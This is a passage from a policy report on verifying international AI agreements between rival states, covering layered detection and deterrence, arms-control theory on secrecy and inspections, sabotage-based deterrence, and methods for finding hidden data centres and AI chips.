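A check that misses some violations can still deter cheating. Harack and colleagues borrow this idea from cryptography, where researchers design procedures that let people who distrust each other compute something together. Researchers traditionally assumed either that everyone would follow the rules, which was too trusting, or that someone might do anything, which made the procedures slow. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*: the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught.

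In Aumann and Lindell's procedure, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens one at random to check it. If one copy is rigged, the checker has an even chance of discovering it. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, the chance rises to nine in ten. Aumann and Lindell call the guaranteed minimum chance of detection the deterrence factor. Their basic version takes only about twice as much work as one that assumes everybody follows the rules.

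The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what the cheat stands to gain. In the simplest version, cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain.

Suppose each of the six layers independently has a 0.3 chance of detecting a particular violation. The 0.3 figure is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real chances. The chance that all six miss the violation is 0.7^6, or about 0.12, so the chance that at least one detects it is about 0.88. To deter the violation, the loss from getting caught then has to be only a little over 1.1 times the gain, compared with 3.3 times for a single layer.

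Suppose a common flaw defeats all six layers one time in five. The chance of detection falls from 0.88 to 0.8 × 0.88, or about 0.71, and the loss from being caught has to be about 1.4 times the gain from cheating. Adding more layers with the same flaw cannot raise the chance of detection above 0.8.

Even 0.71 may be too generous, because it is based on the assumption that the cheating state does not know whether the equipment has the flaw. A state could test the equipment at home until it found a weakness, and then cheat with almost no risk.

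Deterrence also does not stop a state that decides to risk being caught. With a detection rate of 0.88, about one attempt in eight would succeed, and Aumann and Lindell say their guarantee allows for successful cheating. This may be tolerable if each violation does limited harm. Harack and colleagues expect governments to want much more certainty if they think one hidden project could endanger their security.

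### Could one failure defeat several layers?

The three reports disagree most about the layers that depend on people. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues think they could help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in a free country, but assume whistleblowing would not work in armies or secret government projects.

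Their reason is that the state controls whom the verifier meets. It can keep the secret work away from anyone who will give an interview, choose loyal people for it, and threaten their families. Even a well-designed scheme, in which employees regularly travel to a neutral place where they can report violations in private, would not prevent this.

Foreign spies would also find it harder to recruit from a small, closely watched team, so the same precaution weakens all three of these layers. Baker and colleagues add that AI may take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who know enough to report anything. They expect some humans to remain, such as managers and the staff who build and maintain data centres.

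If each layer has an illustrative 0.3 chance of detection, the three personnel layers alone give a combined chance of 1 − 0.7^3, or about 0.66. If secrecy also silenced whistleblowers and interviewees, only intelligence would remain, and the chance would fall to 0.3.

The technical layers also share weaknesses. Network taps and power sensors may send their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, and both need protection from tampering. A mistake in that protection could compromise both. Harack and colleagues suggest running two systems side by side, one using security features in the chips and the other using separate network hardware, so that each has a different basis for trust.

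That would help at known sites but much less with hidden ones, because a verifier can't attach sensors to a data centre it hasn't found. Baker and colleagues' technical answers are to track chips from the factory or to make chips and servers that block forbidden work. They admit that chips with such blocks would be only partly independent of the other layers. Before relying on them, the verifier would have to find the factories, and perhaps the older data centres, by less technical means. If a state had a secret factory or a large stock of old chips, several layers could miss the same violation.

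### False alarms

Aumann and Lindell's definition does not allow an honest party to be accused, but real inspectors cannot rule out false accusations. A cooling fault may make power use jump, and an employee may report something they misunderstood.

Adding layers also adds false alarms. If each of six independent layers had a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm about an honest state, about 26% of years would have at least one. If the other side thought there was a 10% chance of a violation in any year, then at the earlier detection rates an alarm would mean a real violation only about 27% of the time, and a government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would usually be punishing an innocent rival.

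Waiting until at least two layers raised an alarm would reduce false alarms to about 3% of years, and roughly two thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. But the chance of detecting a violation would fall from 0.88 to 0.58. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) examines a similar trade-off in military alliances, where members vote on whether to retaliate against a suspected attacker. Requiring fewer votes makes the threat more credible but also makes a mistaken escalation more likely. For an alliance of four, the model's results favour retaliating once two members vote for it.

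Inspectors can respond to an alarm with questions, however, and hold off on penalties until the evidence is stronger. This makes layered checks more useful than they would be if inspectors simply counted each result as a vote, provided that the host cooperates and there is enough time.

### What would it cost to get caught?

A company caught lying may lose customers or go to court, but a powerful state may simply deny everything. *Calling Out Cheaters*, a later paper in cryptography, addresses a version of this problem in the basic covert model, where someone who catches a cheat cannot prove it to anyone else. The paper's solution is a certificate that the honest party can publish and that a dishonest party cannot forge to frame someone innocent. The paper argues that the fear of public humiliation or legal trouble will deter cheating even when the chance of detection is small.

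A state might be able to publish signed records from a data centre as evidence that another state broke the rules. Evidence from a spy usually would not work, because publishing it could expose the spy. The accused government might also claim that a company broke the rules on its own. Baker and colleagues propose making each government responsible for detecting and reporting violations on its territory, so that a failure to report would suggest that the government was involved.

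Other states would then have to impose a penalty. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, breaking the agreement in return and, at the extreme, cyber or military attacks. All of these would also hurt the country that used them, so a state that expected its rival to hesitate could discount the threat, however good the sensors were.

The cheating state might also keep what it gained. It would still have the weights from a secret training run, and sanctions would not make the model less capable. The other state could restart its own programme, but this would restore the balance only if it learned of the violation early enough.

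In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how early that would have to be. Gan models a leading country and a follower, six months behind, that have both agreed to pause frontier AI development. If the follower broke the agreement on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, which would give the leader time to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years, a secret programme would have enough extra computing power to catch up in 5.7 months, even though neither country had improved its models in the meantime.

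As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter a violation, until the monitoring costs more than they gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months, well short of the five-year pause in one of the proposals Gan considers. The 19-month figure comes from an assumed scenario and is not a forecast.

Halving the resources needed for monitoring extends the period to almost 32 months, while doubling them makes the agreement not worth starting. Gan counts only these resources, not what a country might lose by letting its rival look inside.

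## The case that secrecy and unequal stakes prevent agreement

Sceptics think the most important loss is one that Gan leaves out. A state that lets a rival check its promise may also reveal other secrets, and this can harm it more than the agreement helps it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a general theory of arms control on this idea before anyone applied it to AI. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. Two rivals could in principle save the money by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would lead to anyway, and Coe and Vaynman try to explain why they hardly ever do.

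Rival states are usually said to fail to agree because each fears the other will cheat in secret, an explanation Coe and Vaynman find incomplete. A country could make cheating visible by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and an honest country would seem to have every reason to do so.

### When a deal can exist

In the model, country B may build up its arms, and country A tries to find out whether it has. In each round, A either offers B a settlement of their dispute or takes a costly step, such as sanctions, an arms build-up or war. B decides whether to admit A's monitors and whether to arm in secret. Arming costs B k and succeeds in any one round with probability λ. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B has let the monitors in.

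B will keep a promise not to arm if it expects to lose at least as much from discovery as it would gain from arming. Leaving out the model's discount on later rounds, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, so it is the most A can offer B for complying. G is how much better off B would be if it armed successfully than if A caught and punished it. The bracketed term is the chance that A finds out, either because B's new weapons become obvious or because A detects the attempt first. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, A needs at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt in each round. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

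If A's own spies and satellites can reach 44% detection, the two sides can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to open up, and a security requirement also applies. A must not learn so much that it would rather use the information against B than keep the deal. If A would do so at any level of openness that gave more than 35% detection, no level would satisfy both requirements, and the two countries would go without a deal that could have left them both better off.

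In the model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether B was complying, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results hold when both sides can arm, which is closer to the American and Chinese case. They assume that monitoring never raises a false alarm. They say a modest number of false alarms would not change the results much, but many would make a deal harder to sustain.

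### Three arms races

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors. In captured recordings, Saddam Hussein and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The danger was real, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so an interview about weapons could reveal how to get past his guards. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of guilt.

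Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so nobody had to admit inspectors. But factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and checking them would have meant going inside. A weak country can have as much to hide as a strong one. Britain objected to inspections because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors revealed what one minister called "the bareness of the cupboard", France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

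Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved. Satellites could not track smaller missiles on mobile launchers, so the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 needed inspections. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not tolerate Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Both governments signed the treaty knowing that some cheating could escape these checks.

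Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings make up about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are substantial. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and had to judge from documents how serious each government thought the exposure was. Domestic politics could also explain some of the failures, since opponents of a treaty can demand inspections they know the other side will refuse. Coe and Vaynman reply that this tactic works only because inspections are dangerous to the host.

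### Where AI data centres fit

How dangerous inspections are depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) look at two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how its owners develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are hard to tell apart. The second is integration, meaning how many military and civilian tasks depend on the technology. The more tasks depend on it, the more secrets inspectors are likely to come across.

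Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some of these technologies moved from one group to another as they developed.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements, at first without inspections | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
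| Military use is hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology and, since 1970, space technology: almost no agreements |

Some researchers use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection would expose other military secrets. Satellites entered it in the 1970s, when spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it, and later judged that inspections might reveal too much about its other space systems. Nuclear plants are just as ambiguous, since the same equipment can make fuel or bomb material, but countries can admit inspectors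 because an enrichment plant reveals little about the rest of the armed forces.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Any sign of a military purpose would probably be hidden in the code, and AI will be part of so many weapons and products that revealing one system could expose others. They therefore suggest that states agree on how they may behave rather than what they may possess, though states would then discover a violation only after the damage.

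That forecast extrapolates from other technologies, since AI was not among the 24. It also concerns AI systems, whereas most verification proposals concern the computing behind them. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) places large AI data centres somewhere between missile silos and the fermenters used in biotechnology. A data centre is large and fixed in place, like a silo, but it can do quite different kinds of work, like a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The same chips may serve a chatbot's customers in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon.

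How hard it is to tell military and civilian uses apart depends on the rule. If two countries had to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, inspectors would need to know only whether the chips had done that much training, not what the model was for. A ban on training models for military use would be much harder to check, because one run can produce a model for both purposes. *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) suggests that highly specialised models might be easier to tell apart, but the safety limits built into general models are easy to bypass, so they are weak evidence of how those models will be used. Limits on AI research would be harder still to check. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), this research takes relatively few chips, and data centres and chips are the only part of it with a notable physical footprint. Under any of these rules, military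 and civilian uses would remain integrated, and inspectors would be entering a building that might also work for the army.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work. They make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. They expect such a project to need the largest data centres, which governments could keep apart from the chips that serve their armed forces. They concede that this would change if developers could train superintelligence with far fewer chips or across many sites, as Harack and colleagues assume they can.

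### How the problems feed each other

Better monitoring technology does not always make agreement easier. Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that small satellites help because they observe from outside and reveal nothing a rival could not already see. AI makes agreements harder if the rival uses it to analyse what its inspectors bring home, because the host no longer knows which harmless-looking details will matter. Vaynman argues that the host needs "demonstrable control", or proof of what the monitoring equipment can collect and has collected. A fixed camera offers more of this than a human inspector, who can look around and remember what he saw.

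Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that such problems now make each other worse. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Even if each site reported only totals, a rival might learn from a series of reports how often a laboratory ran experiments and how reliable the country's computing was. It might also work out when the next model was due by combining the totals with satellite pictures, hiring and publications. The rival could keep the figures and analyse them again years later with better AI.

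A government that fears spying will disclose less, which leaves its rival less sure that nobody is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's parliament, armed forces and ministries can then use that doubt to demand stronger proof. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and on the 1963 dispute over whether three or seven inspections a year were enough for a nuclear test ban. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

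The need for secrecy can leave little room for agreement, as a simple example shows. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, and undetected cheating by its rival would cause it a loss of 30. Both sides monitor each other equally closely, so closer monitoring lowers the risk of cheating but exposes more of the state's own secrets. The agreement's net value to the state is 10 minus both the expected loss from cheating and the harm from exposing its secrets.

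| Monitoring | Risk of undetected cheating | Expected loss from cheating | Cost of exposure | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 12 | 1 | −3 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| High | 0.05 | 1.5 | 9 | −0.5 |

No level of monitoring makes the agreement worth signing, though medium monitoring breaks even. If better analysis raises the harm from exposure under medium monitoring from 4 to 6, the net value falls to −2. If both states then withhold data until the harm returns to 4, the risk of undetected cheating might rise to 0.3, and the net value would fall to −3.

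Daley gives reasons to expect this spiral but does not measure it. The opposite happened in the INF talks, where both governments became less afraid of the inspections once the negotiators had narrowed them. Whether a given disclosure reduces doubt more than it increases fear probably has to be determined case by case.

### Filterability

Daley's main remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. A monitoring system must be able to separate the answer to the agreed question from everything else, and the inspected country must be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they were not supposed to see.

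To meet the requirement, the body that runs the checks would have to state what each method could reveal beyond the claim. It would test how much extra information the other side could get by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone kept the records.

If filtering halved the harm from exposure in the example, low monitoring would still be worth −2.5, but medium would be worth 2 and high would be worth 4. The best choice would therefore move from medium to high.

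No one knows whether the costs can be halved. Daley points to research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but says that this does not show a whole system could withstand a hostile state. A filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. He hopes to slow the spiral but does not claim to stop it. For the political half of the problem, he wants the parties to agree in advance how they will test alleged ways of cheating, so that opponents cannot cite every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless.

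### What a leader and a laggard want

In the example both states had the same stakes, but the country that is ahead and the country that is behind usually want different things. Daley's agreement would only give each side warning of the other's large training runs, without limiting what either could train. This suits both sides if they expect any lead to be temporary, since neither gives up much by announcing a run and both avoid panicked reactions to surprises. If a large enough lead would bring lasting dominance, the country behind would still welcome the warning, but the leader would be giving its rival time to respond and getting little in return.

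For instance, the agreement might be worth 1 to the leader and 15 to the laggard before either side subtracts its expected losses. With high monitoring and the losses from exposure halved, the net value would be −5 for the leader and 9 for the laggard. Perfect filtering would not persuade the leader, because the remaining risk of cheating would still leave its net value at −0.5.

The laggard could offer trade or other concessions in exchange. If these were worth 6, the leader would end up with 1 and the laggard with 3. Coe and Vaynman's model allows for such bargains, and they argue that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. But a leader that expects lasting dominance may think it can get the same concessions later without giving anything up. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*,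 start from AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is also why the United States and China are investing so much in it.

A state that is behind may also refuse an agreement if it sets limits instead of giving warning. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it has caught up with the United States, since a limit could make its inferiority permanent. A state's openness also affects its willingness to accept inspections. In the Cold War the United States favoured them partly because the Soviet Union could already learn so much about it from public sources, while the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. The United States has more AI computing to declare today, but China might lose more secrecy for each site it opened.

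Katzke and Futerman think both countries should be more willing to agree if they believe superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. If it could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A rushed project would also be more likely to lose control of the system, and even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government. The winner of such a race might therefore gain very little.

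They model this as a game in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one ninth, or about 11%. With these payoffs, quite weak verification would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that believed it could keep control of the technology and survive any attack might put that payoff at 12. It would then do better by racing, whatever its rival did, and no amount of monitoring would give it a reason to stop.

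### Could narrower disclosure be enough?

Optimists accept that transparency has drawbacks but think better design can reduce them. They can point to Harack and colleagues' advice to separate data centres from advanced weapons. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) also supports their case, proposing a system for rival states that owners could quickly add to existing data centres. The optimists' best precedent is the INF Treaty, because the inspections became less revealing between the two rounds of talks while the missiles stayed the same.

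*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) shows where the precedent is weak. INF inspectors could distinguish missile types by measuring neutrons, and any trained expert could check the result. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm. Counting chips or operations is closer to measuring neutrons, so narrow disclosure is more promising for verifying the size of a training run than for verifying what the finished model can do.

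Some information also cannot be filtered out because inspectors need it. A list of sites can always serve as a list of targets, as Vaynman notes of military bases. This is less of a problem for data centres that a rival's satellites have already photographed than for smaller ones that they miss.

A filter at a declared site also cannot rule out undeclared sites. If hidden data centres kept the risk of undetected cheating at 0.3 or more, every level of monitoring in the example would again have a negative value, even with the harm from exposure halved. The INF negotiators could accept that a few missiles might stay hidden, but one hidden training run might matter much more. To look for one, inspectors would need something like the "anytime, anywhere" access that the United States proposed and then could not accept for itself. Each country could instead search with its own satellites and spies,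 which would not require either side to grant more access.

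## Relying on a country's own intelligence and how well it finds hidden computing

A government can watch a rival's AI programme without asking permission or opening its own data centres in return. Its satellites keep working even if the rival breaks a promise or leaves an agreement. Supporters of this approach usually combine intelligence with export controls, which limit what the rival can build, and threats meant to stop it from going too far.

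Export controls work whatever a rival intends, so they don't require anyone to trust what it says. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI and argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. In a 2026 text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. A country with such a large lead has less need for its rival's promises, and it also protects secrets that foreign inspectors might take home.

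A country can rely on its own intelligence and still work on treaties. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends both that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing and that a government-industry consortium build verification technology.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a strategy on self-reliance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that rivals would use preventive sabotage against a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

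Under MAIM, each state spies on the other's most advanced projects. If one seems close to producing superintelligence, the other can sabotage it covertly, launch an open cyberattack on it or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since both sides know this, neither is expected to try building superintelligence. This requires no agreement, and a state that distrusts its rival completely can still take part.

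*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence has some merit because it would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But data centres may become very hard to hack or sabotage. The only threat left would then be a missile strike, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

Other critics doubt that the two sides could see enough of each other's AI work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, which is harder than its proponents admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the proposal doesn't clearly define which work would justify an attack, and that sabotage might not stop a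 project. Because the stakes are high and the information is poor, a frightened government might attack a project that posed no threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while its rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They therefore think threats of sabotage are likely whether or not anyone adopts the doctrine, and recommend adding measures to make those threats more stable. MIRI agrees that states won't just accept the consequences of unrestricted development, but disagrees with them about whether the resulting standoff would last.

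Sabotage depends partly on how well a state can find hidden data centres, and this matters just as much for a treaty. A state can't sabotage a data centre it hasn't found, or accuse anyone of hiding it.

### Ten methods and whose consent they need

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and three colleagues, sets out ten ways to look for forbidden training runs and data centres. It classes five as national technical means, which a state can use with little or no help from the country it suspects. Three others require that country to admit inspectors, and the last two require rules on how manufacturers build chips.

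| Method | Does it need the rival's consent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial observation | No for satellites; aircraft need access to airspace | Small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers | No, but regular interviews do | Small, loyal teams |
| Energy monitoring | No if spies obtain the data; yes for meters | Other industries use power in similar ways |
| Customs records | No | Chips made at home or bought earlier |
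| Financial intelligence | No | Purchases through shell companies |
| Data centre inspections | Yes | Sites nobody has declared |
| Chip factory inspections | Yes | Hidden production |
| AI developer inspections | Yes | Work moved to another organisation |
| Chips that report their location | Yes, and chip makers must take part | Older chips and faked locations |
| Chips that report forbidden use | Yes, and chip makers must take part | Older chips and altered software |

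An agreement can make the first five methods work better. Wasil and colleagues suggest that states could promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and to exchange data, as the United States and Russia did in their nuclear treaties. They consider national technical means a valuable starting point even without such promises, since governments have used them for decades. They expect these methods to reveal large facilities and unusual flows of chips, power or money, but to be poor at detecting software violations and determined concealment.

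The paper relies on precedents from other fields and doesn't measure how often any method would succeed. Some numbers have appeared since.

### How big would a hidden site be?

At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, the run of 10^26 operations in the earlier example takes 2.9 million chip-days. The 10 megawatts (MW) that Koopmanschap and Barten give for 10,000 H100s, based on Nvidia's specifications for its servers, works out at a kilowatt per chip. (Researchers often count other chips in H100-equivalents, the amount of any chip that does as much computing as one H100.)

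| H100s at the site | Power | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^24 operations | Likely cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | 7 hours | Large arrays of cooling towers or water-cooled plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | 3 days | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | 29 days | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or hotel |
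| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | 289 days | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container |

A run of 10^26 operations uses about 69 gigawatt-hours of electricity, however many chips share the work. A cheat can finish it in a month at a conspicuous site, or in most of a year at a site a tenth of the size. A single site smaller than that would take too long to be of much use.

The training limit in the agreement therefore matters a great deal. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would forbid training above a set size, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 10^27, even 100,000 chips would need 289 days to reach the limit, and much of the detection could rely on searching for large buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, sets the limit at 10^24.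 A hundred chips inside a shipping container could exceed that in 289 days. No satellite would pick out such a container, so the draft relies on finding the chips themselves.

The power figures also go out of date quickly. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, a site that needs 10 MW with one generation of chips would need about 2.4 MW with chips three years newer. Better training methods would reduce the power needed further.

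### What satellites can see

Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for in pictures where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less: a very large, flat-roofed hall, rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and clusters of cooling fans. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Pictures taken over time can also show how fast construction is progressing. At sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the imagery didn't match what the companies had announced.

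The report concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may sit in existing buildings or city centres, without the usual signs. Even at a large site, overhead images don't show the number or type of chips inside. Substations are indoors in some hot countries, and water-cooled chillers are often indoors too, so not seeing them from above is weak evidence that a site isn't a data centre.

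Koopmanschap and Barten base their 10 MW detection limit on a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Larger data centres are easier to recognise because cooling towers, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW, look out of place on a small building. A 10 MW data centre can fit in 2,000 square metres, but only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment of a 1 MW data centre looks like a supermarket's.

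This is one small study of data centres that nobody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that active concealment could work even for a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although it would be difficult at the upper end.

Public catalogues of data centers rely on information that a secret project wouldn't release. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the catalogue mentioned earlier draws on building permits as well as satellite images. In one entry quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the researchers estimated that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running at a site, based on turbines that looked connected and tweets by Elon Musk, whose company owns it. China can learn a lot about American computing this way. An American analyst looking for a military site in China would have satellite images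 but probably no permits or tweets to go with them.

### Power and heat

An AI data centre uses a lot of electricity day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings falls when people go home. A verifier that knew how much power a site used could estimate how much computing the site had done. Wasil and colleagues compare this with how economists have used China's energy consumption to question its growth figures.

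Koopmanschap and Barten mention other businesses that use power around the clock, such as telephone exchanges, cold stores, factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers also use about 0.1 MW.

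The verifier also has to get the electricity records, either through the suspected state's cooperation or by spying, because the utility belongs to that state or answers to it. MIRI's draft treaty treats electricity data as easier to share than most intelligence because they are less sensitive. It also suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses an amount of power comparable to a data centre's and a state could convert it into one.

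A data centre with its own power plant wouldn't appear in a utility's records. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, American developers built four such sites in 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2,000 MW. But satellite pictures showed nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites, so leaving the grid can make a large project easier to see. Scher and Thiergart worry more about compact nuclear reactors. Some aircraft carriers already have reactors that could produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, enough for several hundred thousand H100s.

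Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu, which sells thermal satellite images, says it can observe sites day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and that a future group of satellites could return up to 20 times a day. Such images can show whether a known building is operating. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared promising for finding concealed sites too, because so much heat is hard to mask, but they note that a state could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water. Heat also doesn't prove that a building is running AI, since other buildings, such as bakeries, give off heat too.

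### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chips can also be traced through the companies that make and sell them. TSMC dominates manufacturing, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Under MIRI's draft, chip makers and the companies that build chips into servers would provide several years of sales records. If the records showed that a country had received a million chips and inspectors could find only 900,000, the country would have to account for the missing 100,000.

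Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for. However, a verifier can know who owns the chips without knowing where they are.

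A million missing chips could perform 10^26 operations in about three days if they worked together. The accounts would have to be accurate to about one chip in 2,000 to rule out a hidden group of 10,000. Few inventories are that accurate, and this one would have to cover several years of sales, resales, breakdowns and scrap.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, imagines a deal in which the United States and China willingly move almost all chips to sites that both can audit. The group expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips under such a deal. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock is about 300,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in ten days.

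A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate of how much AI computing China could divert without the United States obtaining unambiguous evidence. The 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total, assuming China started a year before the deal and the United States carried out its part competently. Applied to today's stock, even the low end is about 20,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in less than five months. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

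The group still favours the deal. In Plan A, both countries keep developing AI openly under a shared ceiling, so a secret project with 1.5% of the computing would fall far behind. The group calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The same hidden chips would ruin a treaty meant solely to prevent any run above 10^26 operations. The ten-year figure also depends on keeping better training methods from reaching the secret project, which is harder than keeping chips from it.

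### What smuggling shows about the accounts

American export controls have been a long test of the methods based on customs and financial records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Although it has customs data, courts and Nvidia's cooperation, it still doesn't know how many restricted chips have reached China.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers used two methods. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which described almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that had allegedly been diverted or gone missing. The researchers discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had noticed between 10% and 80% of the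 trade, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

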